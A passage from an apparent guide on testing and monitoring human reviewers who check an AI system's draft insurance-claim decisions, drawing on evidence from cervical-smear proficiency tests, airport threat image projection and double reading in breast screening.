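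A workable exam has 81 wrong drafts and 81 sound ones, including lookalikes. At five minutes per draft, the exam takes 13.5 hours, or about two working days. The insurer might require candidates to catch at least 57 errors (70%) and flag no more than 12 sound drafts (15%). A reviewer who on average catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of sound drafts would pass about 93% of the time. A reviewer who catches only 60% of errors, with the same false-alarm rate, would pass about 3% of the time.

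Candidates should not know how many drafts are wrong. The smear test guarantees one slide of each kind, which lets people work out some answers by elimination, as the advisory committee pointed out. Even without that clue, candidates will probably flag drafts more readily in the examination than at work, as PERFORMS readers seem to, so a pass does not show that they will flag enough when errors are rare.

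### Choosing the pass mark

The 70% above is a placeholder. The Angoff method replaces it with a figure based on experts' judgements about each case.

1. Several experts agree on a description of a borderline reviewer, someone only just good enough to work alone.
2. For each wrong draft, every expert privately estimates how many of 100 borderline reviewers would catch the error.
3. The experts compare estimates, discuss large differences and look at how trial reviewers did.
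4. They revise their estimates privately, and the average across all experts and drafts becomes the minimum catch rate.

Here are three experts' first estimates for three wrong drafts.

| Error | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment with an extra zero | 95% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Kitchen-floor claim refused as gradual wear | 60% | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Letter that omits the right to appeal | 70% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
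| Average | 75% | 70% | 65% | 70% |

The borderline reviewer would catch 2.1 of the three errors on average, so the minimum is 70%. The individual experts' averages range from 65% to 75%, so a different panel might choose a different mark. For the false-alarm limit, the experts repeat the exercise with the sound drafts and estimate how many borderline reviewers would wrongly flag each one.

The experts may lower the pass mark after seeing the trial results. Once they learn that only 42% of working reviewers caught the kitchen-floor error, they might cut their estimate from 60% to 45%, which lowers the minimum to 65%. That is reasonable if they had misjudged how well the evidence was hidden. But if the working reviewers aren't good enough, people who miss too many wrongful refusals would pass under the new mark. The experts should decide what claimants need before they see how current staff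 perform.

In the borderline-group method, trainers judge candidates rather than cases. Without seeing the examination scores, they sort candidates into three groups, which are clearly ready, clearly not ready and borderline. The pass mark is the middle score of the borderline group. If nine borderline candidates catch 47, 50, 52, 54, 56, 58, 59, 62 and 65 of the examination's 81 errors, the pass mark is 56, or 69%.

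The borderline-group method bases the pass mark on candidates' actual scores, but it needs enough borderline candidates and trainers who can identify them. Trainers have to judge candidates by watching them review cases with known answers, not by their ordinary work. A small insurer could start with the Angoff method and check the pass mark against borderline candidates' scores after a few rounds of examinations.

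Neither method gives a harmful miss more weight than a trivial one. Suppose 27 of the 81 errors are severe and 54 are minor. A candidate who catches 50 minor errors but only 9 severe ones has a catch rate of 73% and would pass. If each severe error counts three times as much, the score is (50 + 9 × 3) ÷ (54 + 27 × 3), or 57%, and the candidate fails.

The weights should come from the costs in the job analysis. Weighting makes the score less precise because it depends more heavily on fewer cases. With these weights, a test with 81 errors measures a candidate about as precisely as one with 61 equally weighted errors. Automatic failure for missing one severe error is the extreme form of weighting. If a test has two severe errors, a reviewer who catches 95% of such errors would fail about one time in ten. The insurer should reserve automatic failure for errors that no competent reviewer could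 miss.

### Reliability, equivalent forms and retakes

A test's reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between candidates rather than chance. Suppose candidates' true catch rates average 70% and typically differ from that by 10 points. On a test with ten known errors, chance alone typically moves a score by about 14 points, and reliability is 0.33. With 81 errors, chance moves it by about five points and reliability rises to 0.80. Reaching 0.90, a common target for tests that decide people's careers, would take about 180 errors.

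These figures depend on who takes the test. If all the candidates are about equally good, reliability falls even though each score is as precise as before, because there are few real differences to detect. High reliability also doesn't show that the test measures the right thing, since an exam on an unrelated subject, such as the history of insurance, could rank people very consistently.

Anyone who retakes the examination needs an equivalent form, a different set of cases that is equally hard. The insurer should match the forms by error type, severity and difficulty, and compare how trial reviewers do on each. If a new form replaces ten errors that 70% of borderline reviewers catch with ten that only 40% catch, those reviewers will catch three fewer on average, so the minimum should drop from 57 to 54.

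Retakes let competent people recover from bad luck, but they also give weak candidates more chances to pass by luck. The US sequence has two 10-slide tests and one 20-slide test. Under the equal-weight model, if candidates don't improve between attempts, someone who is right 90% of the time has about a 98% chance of passing at least one of these tests, and someone who is right 80% of the time has about a 69% chance. In 2007, 415 of the 434 people who took the second test passed it, according to *2007 National Cytology Proficiency Testing Results* (2008). That is consistent with competent people recovering from bad luck, but some weak readers probably passed too.

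Crothers and her colleagues report that most laboratories offer no remedial training after a first failure. An insurer should give candidates practice on the kinds of error they missed before they retake the examination. If a candidate retakes it without training, the insurer should combine the results of both attempts, so that a lucky second result does not override the first.

An expert should re-check the cases a candidate got wrong before a failure is confirmed. One US provider of the smear test did this routinely. When someone failed, it had people who didn't know the expected answer read the slide again. If the slide no longer met the standard, the provider withdrew it and changed the result of anyone who had failed because of it.

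Some candidates will still score too close to the pass mark to judge reliably. Someone who catches exactly 57 of 81 errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 60% to 79%. If the minimum rose from 57 to 61, a reviewer with a true catch rate of 65% would pass about 3% of the time instead of nearly 20%. But a reviewer with a true rate of 75% would fail nearly half the time instead of about 14%.

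The insurer could avoid choosing between these by passing candidates who catch 61 or more, failing those who catch 52 or fewer, and having the rest review another 40 wrong and 40 sound drafts. It would then apply the 70% and 15% limits to their combined results. The extra drafts narrow the margin only from 10 points to about 8, so a colleague should also re-check the drafts that these candidates accept during their first weeks at work.

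## Planting known errors in live work

Half the drafts in the entry examination are wrong, but on the job only one in a hundred is wrong. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In laboratory searches, miss rates have risen from 10% to 30% or 40% when researchers made targets rarer and changed nothing else. An employer can try to counter this effect by planting errors, which means mixing drafts it knows are wrong into a reviewer's ordinary cases. Since it knows the right answers, it can also use planted errors to measure catch rates at work.

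### Why people miss rare errors

The main cause is that people become less ready to flag. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In each, people searched for a target that appeared in about half the cases under one condition and in 30% or fewer under the other. When targets were rare, their criterion (c) was higher by 1.80 standard deviations of the spread between people, not by 1.80 units of c. The researchers report this as g = −1.80 because they subtract the rare condition from the common one. Sensitivity (d′) did not reliably change.

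Even a moderate shift in criterion can let many errors through. In the first table, two reviewers who differed only in criterion caught 71% and 44% of errors. Some reluctance to flag is reasonable when errors are rare, because most suspicious-looking drafts are then sound, but with the stakes assumed earlier, the claims reviewer should still favor neither flagging nor passing a draft.

People may also give up searching sooner when they seldom find anything. A claims reviewer might accept a draft without opening the surveyor's report.

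Professional experience does not seem to reduce the shift. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in its size between novices and professionals. The average may be an overestimate because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked the data needed for inclusion. The direction of the shift is much less doubtful, since the researchers expect nearly all future studies of this kind to find the same one. However, most low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of cases, and few went below the insurer's 1%.

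### How feedback changes the effect

Telling people the right answer after every case may make the problem worse. In the meta-analysis, the criterion shift was about 0.97 standard deviations larger in studies that gave such feedback than in those that gave none. When errors are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that accepting was correct, so people learn to expect no errors. Summary feedback after a block of cases made no reliable difference, but all six estimates came from one publication, which is too little evidence for an insurer to judge whether weekly totals are safer.

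In some classification tasks, people drift the opposite way. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people dots ranging from blue to purple. As blue dots became rarer, participants began calling purple ones blue. The same thing happened when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether written research proposals were unethical. Warning people about the drift, or paying them to resist it, did not stop it.

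Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) produced drifts in both directions with the same dots in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. They cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% and analysed the answers of 51 people. With feedback after every dot, participants became less likely to call a given dot blue, and without feedback they became more likely to. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed.

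Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how often they say "no" and compensate by saying "yes" more, while people with feedback say "yes" less because they notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms.

A claims reviewer gets no verdict after each draft. In tasks closer to professional work, the drift towards flagging too much without such feedback has been weak or absent. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, found only a weak drift when people judged images of skin lesions without feedback. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, tested novices and experts on images of blood cells. Without feedback, neither group's criterion shifted significantly in either direction.

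Reviewing AI outputs is probably more like the search tasks than the coloured dots, because the reviewer usually has to find a fact in a file and knows from the start that errors are rare. Reviewers also get little feedback, and it is one-sided, because a claims handler sends back a sound draft they flagged but nobody notices the errors they miss. That should make them less ready to flag drafts, although nobody has tested this on claims.

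Decisions with vague boundaries may be an exception. A reviewer judging whether a letter explains a refusal clearly enough might object to smaller and smaller faults as bad letters become rarer. The insurer should therefore track false alarms separately for each kind of decision.

### Bursts of errors and scattered errors

In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets, including making them slow down and having them search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) reports that the only method that raised detection was inserting short runs of cases in which targets were common and searchers got feedback.

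*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which participants searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a target, without feedback. Interspersed among these were ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained a target, and participants got feedback on those. They then missed targets no more often in the 1,000 images than in the bursts, but they raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same. In later experiments with cervical-smear readers and newly trained airport screeners, bursts also improved sensitivity.

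For bursts on that scale, the insurer would have to add 200 practice drafts to every 500 live ones, which is 16 hours of extra work a week. The effect also wears off within a few dozen cases, so a single burst on Monday morning would probably do little for Thursday's drafts.

Scattering single errors through the work interrupts it less than planting them in a burst. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. The researchers added 50 more displays with feedback, either in one burst in the middle, where half contained a T, or scattered throughout, where all did. Both methods raised detection in the ordinary displays by similar amounts, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

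The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In their next experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were of one letter, students became better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. When the planted targets were split 80 to 20, students became better at finding both letters, but improved more on the more common one.

Eye tracking helped explain why. Students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers planted most often, and overlooked fewer targets altogether, but they were no better at recognising a target once they had looked at it. A claims reviewer who often sees planted water-damage errors may likewise check the surveyor's report first and still miss a wrong exchange rate.

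In another experiment, Becker and colleagues gave only some students feedback on the planted displays. Detection rose from 68.7% to 74.4% across both groups, so planting can improve detection without feedback. But only students who got feedback improved at finding the letter that appeared less often. Unlike feedback on every case, which confirms that errors are rare, feedback on planted errors shows people errors.

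The insurer would plant far fewer errors than these researchers did. In the two-letter experiments, planting raised the share of displays with a target from 20% to 40%. Adding ten drafts with planted errors to the insurer's 500 would raise the share of drafts with errors from 1% to about 2.9% (15 in 510).

Estimates of how much this would help vary widely. In the meta-analysis, each percentage point of difference in prevalence was associated with a criterion shift of 0.054 standard deviations. At that rate, an increase of 1.9 points would undo only about 0.1 of the 1.80 shift. But Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security and found a logarithmic relationship between frequency and detection. If that relationship held up to 50%, raising the error rate from 1% to 2.9% would recover just over a quarter of the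 lost detection.

If planting raised the catch rate by 5.7 percentage points, as it did in the feedback experiment, a reviewer with five natural errors a week would catch one more about every three and a half weeks, and would spend just under three hours on planted drafts in that time. That could be worthwhile if the extra error caught is a wrongful refusal, but the gain is small enough that measuring reviewers may be the better reason to plant errors.

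### Planted cases compared with double screening

Chen and Howe tested whether planted cases could replace a second reader in breast screening. In double screening, two people read every image and a third settles disagreements. In the alternative, one person read each image, and the researchers used the time saved to add enough planted targets, with feedback, that 44% of all images contained a target, compared with 4% of the real images. A second person then checked the reader's flags, and a third checked any flags the second rejected.

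In the first experiment, students looked for a faint letter T. Those who saw planted targets found more of the real ones, and there was weak evidence that their sensitivity improved. The second experiment used blurred discs that looked more like tumours and were easier to confuse with the background. Students again found more targets, but their false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and their sensitivity was no better than with double screening. Chen and Howe concluded that hospitals should not try the method.

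Each experiment had only seven pairs of first readers, and none of the participants were radiologists. Still, the difference between the two results can help an insurer decide where to plant errors. Planting seems to help most when an error is obvious once someone looks at it, such as an extra zero in a payment. It may mainly produce more false alarms when wrong drafts closely resemble sound ones, as with sudden leaks and gradual wear.

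### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have planted targets in live work for years. Threat image projection puts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it projected the item. If it did, the screener checks the bag again without the projected image; otherwise, staff inspect the bag.

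The system is meant to show screeners threats more often, keep them interested and measure how many threats they find. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that adopted it detected more threats than airports that had not. Under European Union rules, a screener whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

Some of the images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from their own airport and judged 34% unrealistic, either because of a visual fault, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or because no attacker would hide a weapon where the image showed it. The problem affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag.

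Screeners may learn to look for faults in the planted images instead of weapons, and their scores will then overstate how many real threats they would find. One remedy is to prepare and check a complete image of a bag and its threat in advance, but this works only where screeners cannot see the real bag. An insurer can plant a complete, checked file in the same way, because claims reviewers never see the damage in person, such as a ruined kitchen floor.

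In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined whether the scores are good enough to judge individuals. They analysed almost 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners over four years at a European airport, where the system projected a threat into 2.9% of bags. On average, a screener had to see 125 projected threats for their score to reach a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9.

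Those numbers grew as the screeners' scores improved. A reliability of 0.7 took 93 threats in the first half-year and 189 in the last. By then, screeners were finding so many of the projected threats that their scores differed little. They may have become more skilled or come to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

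The scores did predict performance against real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to carry prohibited items through security in their bags, and screeners with higher projection scores were more likely to find the items. But screeners found only 79% of them, a lower rate than for projected threats. A score of 90% on planted errors therefore doesn't mean someone catches 90% of natural ones. The airport also had no usable data on false alarms, so some high scorers may simply have flagged more bags.

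### A procedure for AI outputs

Most of this evidence concerns images and may not apply to reading claims files. The insurer should treat the following procedure as a trial and compare reviewers who get planted errors with reviewers who do not.

Ten planted errors a week would take each reviewer about 48 minutes. The computer should insert planted drafts at random, with a 1 in 50 chance after each live draft. The weekly number will then usually fall between 4 and 16. With exactly two a day, a reviewer who had found both by lunchtime might check less carefully in the afternoon.

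The mix of planted errors should follow the errors the AI system makes, because planting one type may not help reviewers catch the others. In the earlier figures, the water-damage pattern accounts for 32% of errors and the currency pattern for 8%. An average week would therefore include three planted water-damage errors, one currency error and six from outside both patterns. Those six should rotate through every other known type and include both wrongful refusals and wrongful payments. The cases should come from the live-use set of the error library, and no reviewer should see the same one twice.

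Reviewers should learn that a draft was planted as soon as they have decided on it, whether or not they caught the error. If they missed it, the screen should show the evidence and give them two minutes to go back to it. If they caught it, telling them immediately saves a claims handler from investigating an invented case.

Reviewers must also understand that if no message follows a flag, the draft was not planted but may still contain an error. Buser and colleagues warn that airport screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it did not project a threat. Every live draft a reviewer flags should still go to a claims handler.

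No planted decision should reach a claimant. The safest method is to use a complete file from a closed claim, with new names and dates and no working address or bank details. Each file needs a hidden code that blocks letters and payments even if the reviewer accepts the draft. At the end of each day, a second program should check everything about to go out against the list of planted cases and stop any match. If the insurer alters a live draft instead, a reviewer must check the original before it goes out, just as airport screeners check the bag again. The insurer should test the process on dummy claims before using it on real work.

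Staff should know that the insurer plants errors, roughly how often, who sees the scores and what consequences the scores can have, but they do not need to know which drafts are planted. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted targets, and the airport screeners that Buser and colleagues studied knew about the system, so telling staff need not defeat the purpose. Disguised tests of the whole workflow have a different aim and need their own rules.

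### Using the scores

The insurer can measure false alarms better than the airport could, because claims handlers check every live draft that a reviewer flags. Suppose a reviewer caught 80% of errors and flagged 10% of sound drafts in the entry examination, for a d′ of 2.12 and a c of 0.22. Six months later, they catch 60% of planted errors and flag 2% of sound live drafts, for a d′ of 2.31 and a c of 0.90. They can apparently still tell good drafts from bad but have become much less willing to flag. Part of the change may be because more of the examination's sound drafts were lookalikes. Even so, a short practice session with many errors would make more sense than another course on policy exclusions.

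Scores from a few weeks are too imprecise to judge any reviewer. If errors planted in claims distinguished between reviewers about as well as projected threats distinguished between screeners, planting ten a week would give these results.

| Period | Planted errors | Reliability | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10 | 0.16 | Feedback on each case |
| 13 weeks | 130 | 0.71 | Comparing teams, or a first sign that someone needs help |
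| 26 weeks | 260 | 0.83 | Deciding who needs more training |
| 52 weeks | 520 | 0.91 | Supporting evidence in a decision about someone's job |

The more favourable assumptions used for the entry examination gave a reliability of 0.80 with only 81 errors, or about eight weeks of planting. Once the insurer has six months of results, it should calculate its own figure by randomly splitting each reviewer's planted errors into two halves and checking how closely the two scores agree across reviewers.

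A missed planted error should not lead to discipline by itself. Some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their projection scores, but that gives people a reason to hunt for planted cases and share what they know about them. If a reviewer's score stays low for six months, the insurer should offer practice on the errors they missed, then have them take an equivalent form of the entry examination.

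Scores on an examination with many errors can partly predict how well people perform when errors are rare. Peltier and Becker tested 141 students on two searches, one with a target in half the displays and one with a target in 10% of them, and found a correlation of 0.67 between the scores. That leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, and 10% is ten times the insurer's error rate. The insurer should therefore consider a reviewer's examination result, their planted-error score and an expert's re-check of a sample of their live decisions before deciding anything about their job.

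## Using a second reviewer and learning from disagreements

Planting errors is likely to raise a reviewer's catch rate only slightly. Double review, in which two people judge the same output and a rule settles their disagreements, costs more. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service*, Scotland's breast screening programme has worked this way since 1990.

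### How double reading works in breast screening

Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, describe the procedure at 46 English screening centres.

1. One reader examines a woman's mammograms and records whether to recall her for further tests.
2. Another reader examines the same images. In independent ("blinded") reading, the software hides the first reader's opinion behind the word "Entered". In non-independent reading, the second reader can see it.
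3. If neither reader wants to recall the woman, she gets a normal result. If both do, she usually comes back for tests, though some centres discuss these cases too, to keep recalls down.
4. If the readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration. A third reader decided at 13 of the centres, and a group of two or more readers decided at the other 33.

The rule for settling disagreements can greatly affect how many people are recalled. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) analysed a year of records for 805,206 women in England. First readers wanted to recall 4.76% of them. Recalling every woman picked by either reader would have raised the rate to 6.19%, but arbitration brought it down to 4.08%, lower than the first readers' rate. The second reader alone spotted 627 of the 7,055 cancers found, or about one for every 1,280 women screened. These cancers tended to be smaller and of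 lower grade, so finding them early may do less good.

Without arbitration, a second reader finds more cancers but also recalls more women. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* describes a Dutch series of 99,013 mammograms in which the second reader found 82 more cancers by recalling 612 more women. About 13% of these extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 21% of the first reader's recalls.

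The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) combine several studies of double reading, in which two readers check each mammogram and disagreements are settled by consensus or arbitration. Double reading found 8% more cancers than single reading, and 22% fewer women developed an interval cancer, one that appears between a normal screen and the next appointment. Recalls rose by an estimated 8%, but the true change could be zero. The guidelines recommend double reading only conditionally, partly because most studies used old film mammograms. They also note that double reading helps more when readers are less experienced.

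A second reader roughly doubles the cost of reading. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* (Posso, Carles and colleagues, 2016) compared the two methods for 28,636 women in Barcelona. Double reading found 148 cancers, 11 more than single reading would have found. Staff costs for reading and follow-up rose from €123,052 to €255,363, and finding each extra cancer cost €16,684 once further tests were included. This last figure is very uncertain because it is based on so few extra cancers.

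Double review would be relatively more expensive for the insurer than for breast screening. Readers spend an average of 33 to 48 seconds on a screening mammogram, according to the European Commission, so reading is a small part of the cost of screening. Reviewing 500 claims a second time, at about five minutes each, would require another full-time reviewer.

### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of errors, and one reviewer's misses have nothing to do with the other's. Both miss 40% of 40%, or 16%, so together they catch 84%:

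1 − (0.40 × 0.40) = 0.84

Reviewers who took the same course and work from the same screen probably share some misses. Suppose a quarter of errors are invisible to both, and each reviewer catches 80% of the rest. Each still catches 0.75 × 0.80, or 60%, so their individual scores look the same as before. But together they catch only 72%:

0.75 × [1 − (0.20 × 0.20)] = 0.72

A third reviewer with the same blind spot would raise this to 74%, and no number of such reviewers could get past 75%.

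The table shows both cases for the claims week, assuming that each reviewer also flags 10% of sound drafts, independently of the other, and that an arbiter has the same accuracy as the two reviewers.

| Rule | Errors caught, of 5, if misses are independent | Errors caught, of 5, with the shared blind spot | Sound drafts flagged, of 495 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 3.0 | 3.0 | 50 |
| Flag if either reviewer flags | 4.2 | 3.6 | 94 |
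| Arbiter settles disagreements | 3.2 | 3.4 | 14 |

Arbitration removes most false alarms, as it did in England, but an arbiter who is no better than the reviewers also rejects many correct flags. The insurer should choose an arbiter with more expertise and give them more time per claim. The arbiter would see about 90 disputed drafts a week, nearly all of them correct.

The blind spot also changes which rule is best. If a wrong decision matters 99 times as much as a sound one, as assumed earlier, flagging whatever either reviewer flags is slightly better than arbitration when the reviewers' misses are independent. With the shared blind spot, that rule catches only 0.24 more errors a week than arbitration, too few to justify 80 more false alarms.

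In 40 hours, the second reviewer catches 1.2 more errors if the two reviewers' misses are independent (one per 33 hours), and 0.6 more if they share the blind spot (one per 67 hours). Training aimed at the blind spot could achieve more. If both reviewers learned to catch 90% of the errors they can already see, up from 80%, the pair's catch rate would rise only from 72% to 74%. If each instead learned to catch half of the errors that are now invisible, and their remaining misses were independent, it would rise to 91%.

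The insurer can compare reviewers' answers on the entry examination to see whether they share a blind spot. If two people each miss 40% of its 81 errors, they should have about 13 misses in common if their misses are independent, but about 23 in the blind-spot case. The insurer can then see which types of error make up the excess. If most of those errors misapply the same exclusion, the course may have taught it badly. Pairing a claims handler with someone who has worked as a surveyor might also help, provided they miss different errors.

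### Discussing disagreements

When an arbiter settles a disagreement, at least one reviewer learns of a mistake that would have gone unnoticed in ordinary work. In the blind-spot case, about 1.2 errors a week are caught by only one reviewer, which would give the insurer around 60 natural errors a year for its library.

Radiology departments discuss errors in discrepancy meetings. *Does learning from mistakes have to be painful?* describes five years of these meetings in Leeds, England. The organisers collected recurring errors and used them for local and national teaching. They also began showing "good spots", where a radiologist had noticed something easy to miss, because public criticism can make people ashamed, defensive and less willing to take part. Trainers can use a list of recurring errors to decide what to teach, but the list does not show that teaching made those errors rarer.

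*Error and discrepancy in radiology* suggests ways to make meetings less uncomfortable. The organiser can show a few key images instead of the full file, which makes it harder to identify the radiologist. Departments that let people comment online when it suited them had significantly better participation. A Swedish programme, eCare Feedback, uses cases in which two radiologists reported on the same scan and disagreed.

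The insurer could hold a monthly meeting to discuss ten disputed claims, with reviewers' names removed. As in a practice session, staff should decide each claim before hearing the answer. Some of the ten should be sound drafts that a reviewer flagged unnecessarily.

### Reviewing cancers that appear between screens

Comparing two reviewers' answers will not reveal an error that both missed. Breast screening programmes find some of these errors when a woman is diagnosed with an interval cancer, meaning one found after a normal screening result and before her next screening is due. England's official guidance, *Breast screening*, sets out how to review these cases.

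1. At least two reviewers independently examine the old screening images, without seeing the images from the diagnosis.
2. They record anything abnormal and how suspicious it looks.
3. They then look at the diagnostic images and check whether the abnormality is where the cancer appeared.
4. They classify the original reading. It is "unsatisfactory" only if the cancer is obvious and every reviewer would have recalled the woman. If the reviewers disagree, or the sign is obvious only with hindsight, it is "satisfactory with learning points".

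In England, screening finds about nine cancers per 1,000 women, and about three more per 1,000 appear before the next screen. About 80% of these interval cancers were not visible on the earlier mammogram. Another 13% had signs so subtle that most readers would have missed them, and most readers would have caught the remaining 7%. Double reading therefore missed visible signs of cancer in roughly 0.6 women per 1,000, nearly as many as the 0.8 per 1,000 whose cancers only the second reader found in the English records.

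The share of interval cancers that counts as missed depends heavily on how they are reviewed. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* describes an Italian study in which three radiologists reread the earlier mammograms of 130 women with interval cancers, mixed with normal ones. The study classed 22% of the cancers as missed and another 24%, which only one radiologist recalled, as showing minimal signs. Mixing in normal cases limits hindsight bias because reviewers do not know which women developed cancer.

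The English guidance says these reviews improve readers' ability to detect small cancers, but gives no measurements. They are more clearly useful for finding errors that both readers miss. For the insurer, the equivalent of an interval cancer is a successful appeal or a payment that an auditor later finds was wrong. Two reviewers should reread the original file and draft without seeing the appeal letter, with the draft mixed in among several sound ones. If both accept the faulty draft again, the insurer has probably found a blind spot that the course should cover.

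### From scored peer review to peer learning

For two decades, many American radiologists checked one another through RADPEER, a scheme run by the American College of Radiology. According to the College's *RADPEER*, a radiologist reading a new scan often also looks at the patient's earlier images and can score a colleague's interpretation of them on a standard scale. This takes little extra work, and practices can use the scores to calculate each radiologist's error rate.

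The RADPEER scheme probably misses many errors. Chaudhry, Del Gaizo and colleagues surveyed participants in 2018 for *Forty-One Million RADPEER Reviews Later*. Radiology Business reports that respondents often thought colleagues underreported errors for fear of causing offence or punishment. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* contrasts the low disagreement rates in such schemes with rates that can reach 30% or more in blinded studies. Part of the gap arises because research studies include more abnormal scans, which give people more to disagree about.

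Peer learning reviews cases without scoring them. *Peer Learning and Operationalizing During COVID-19 Pandemic and Beyond* describes a hospital department where radiologists submit cases, some compulsory and some voluntary, and a committee meets monthly to draw lessons from them. In Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review*, Itri and colleagues argue for choosing cases deliberately. Their approach brought in more of the complex scans that radiologists often skip in random review because they take longer.

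*Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* reports that radiologists submitted more errors after switching from scored review to peer learning, and found peer learning more useful. More reports do not mean fewer mistakes, but errors must be reported before anyone can teach from them. Scored review very rarely identified poor performers, so removing scores takes away little protection against them.

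Most radiologists who answered a survey had moved to peer learning, according to Health Imaging's *Most radiologists have moved toward peer learning, but many want more standardization*. The American College of Radiology has announced a replacement for RADPEER that combines routine peer review with case conferences and other peer learning.

An insurer can separate the two purposes, evaluating reviewers and learning from disagreements, more easily than a hospital can. It can judge individual reviewers on the entry examination and planted errors, which do not require colleagues to score one another, and keep the results of disagreement meetings out of personnel files. Reviewers then have less reason to hide a mistake.

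An organisation that avoids blaming its reviewers should still tell the person harmed about the error. If a review in England classes a missed cancer as "unsatisfactory", the hospital must follow the duty of candour, a legal duty to be open with patients when care goes wrong. An insurer that finds it wrongly refused a claim should tell the claimant and pay, even if the reviewer who missed the error stays anonymous in the meeting.

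### Rechecking a sample

Laboratories that read cervical smears in the United States use a form of second review that takes less work. The federal rules in *Laboratory Requirements* require a supervisor or experienced colleague to re-examine at least 10% of the cases that screening staff judged negative, before the laboratory reports those results. The sample must include random cases and patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. When a patient is found to have a serious abnormality, the laboratory must also re-examine any of that patient's negative smears from the previous five years.

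Suppose the claims reviewer catches 60% of errors and flags 10% of sound drafts. They accept about 448 drafts a week, including two with errors. Rechecking a random 10% of these takes almost four hours and covers 45 drafts, which contain an average of only 0.2 errors. A perfect rechecker would find one error about every five weeks, and one who also catches 60% would find one about every eight weeks. The 90% of missed errors outside the sample would still go out.

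The recheck is a poor way to judge one reviewer. Over three months, a perfect rechecker would find an average of 1.3 missed errors for a reviewer who catches 80% of errors and 3.9 for one who catches 40%, and chance could easily hide the difference. Pooling the results for 20 reviewers would give about 200 missed errors a year, enough to show which types the team misses most.

Adding high-risk cases helps far more than enlarging the sample. In the earlier figures, about eight refusals a week cite gradual wear as the cause of water damage, and 1.6 of them are wrong. If the reviewer is as accurate on these as on other drafts, they accept about six, which contain an average of 0.64 errors. Rechecking all six takes half an hour. If the insurer fills the rest of the 45 places at random, the sample contains about 0.76 errors a week, nearly four times as many as a purely random one. The random cases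 are still necessary because they can reveal error types missing from the high-risk list.

AI can also select cases for a further check. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on a trial among women with normal mammograms whom an AI system rated as high-risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an additional MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. MRI is a different test, though, so a second person reading the same mammograms might find far less.

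The smear rules also limit workload. Within the maximum of 100 slides a day, each person's supervisor must set an individual limit, based partly on the 10% recheck, and reconsider it at least every six months. Laboratories may not treat 100 as a target. The claims reviewer checks 500 drafts a week, or 100 a day, so the insurer's normal workload equals the smear laboratories' maximum. Claims are different work, but the insurer could also set individual limits and give fewer drafts to anyone whose catch rate falls as the day goes on.

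### When AI becomes one of the readers

The strongest evidence on replacing some second readings with AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI marked suspicious areas for radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them read it. AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

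Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results, after two years of follow-up.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000 women) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000 women) |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
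| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

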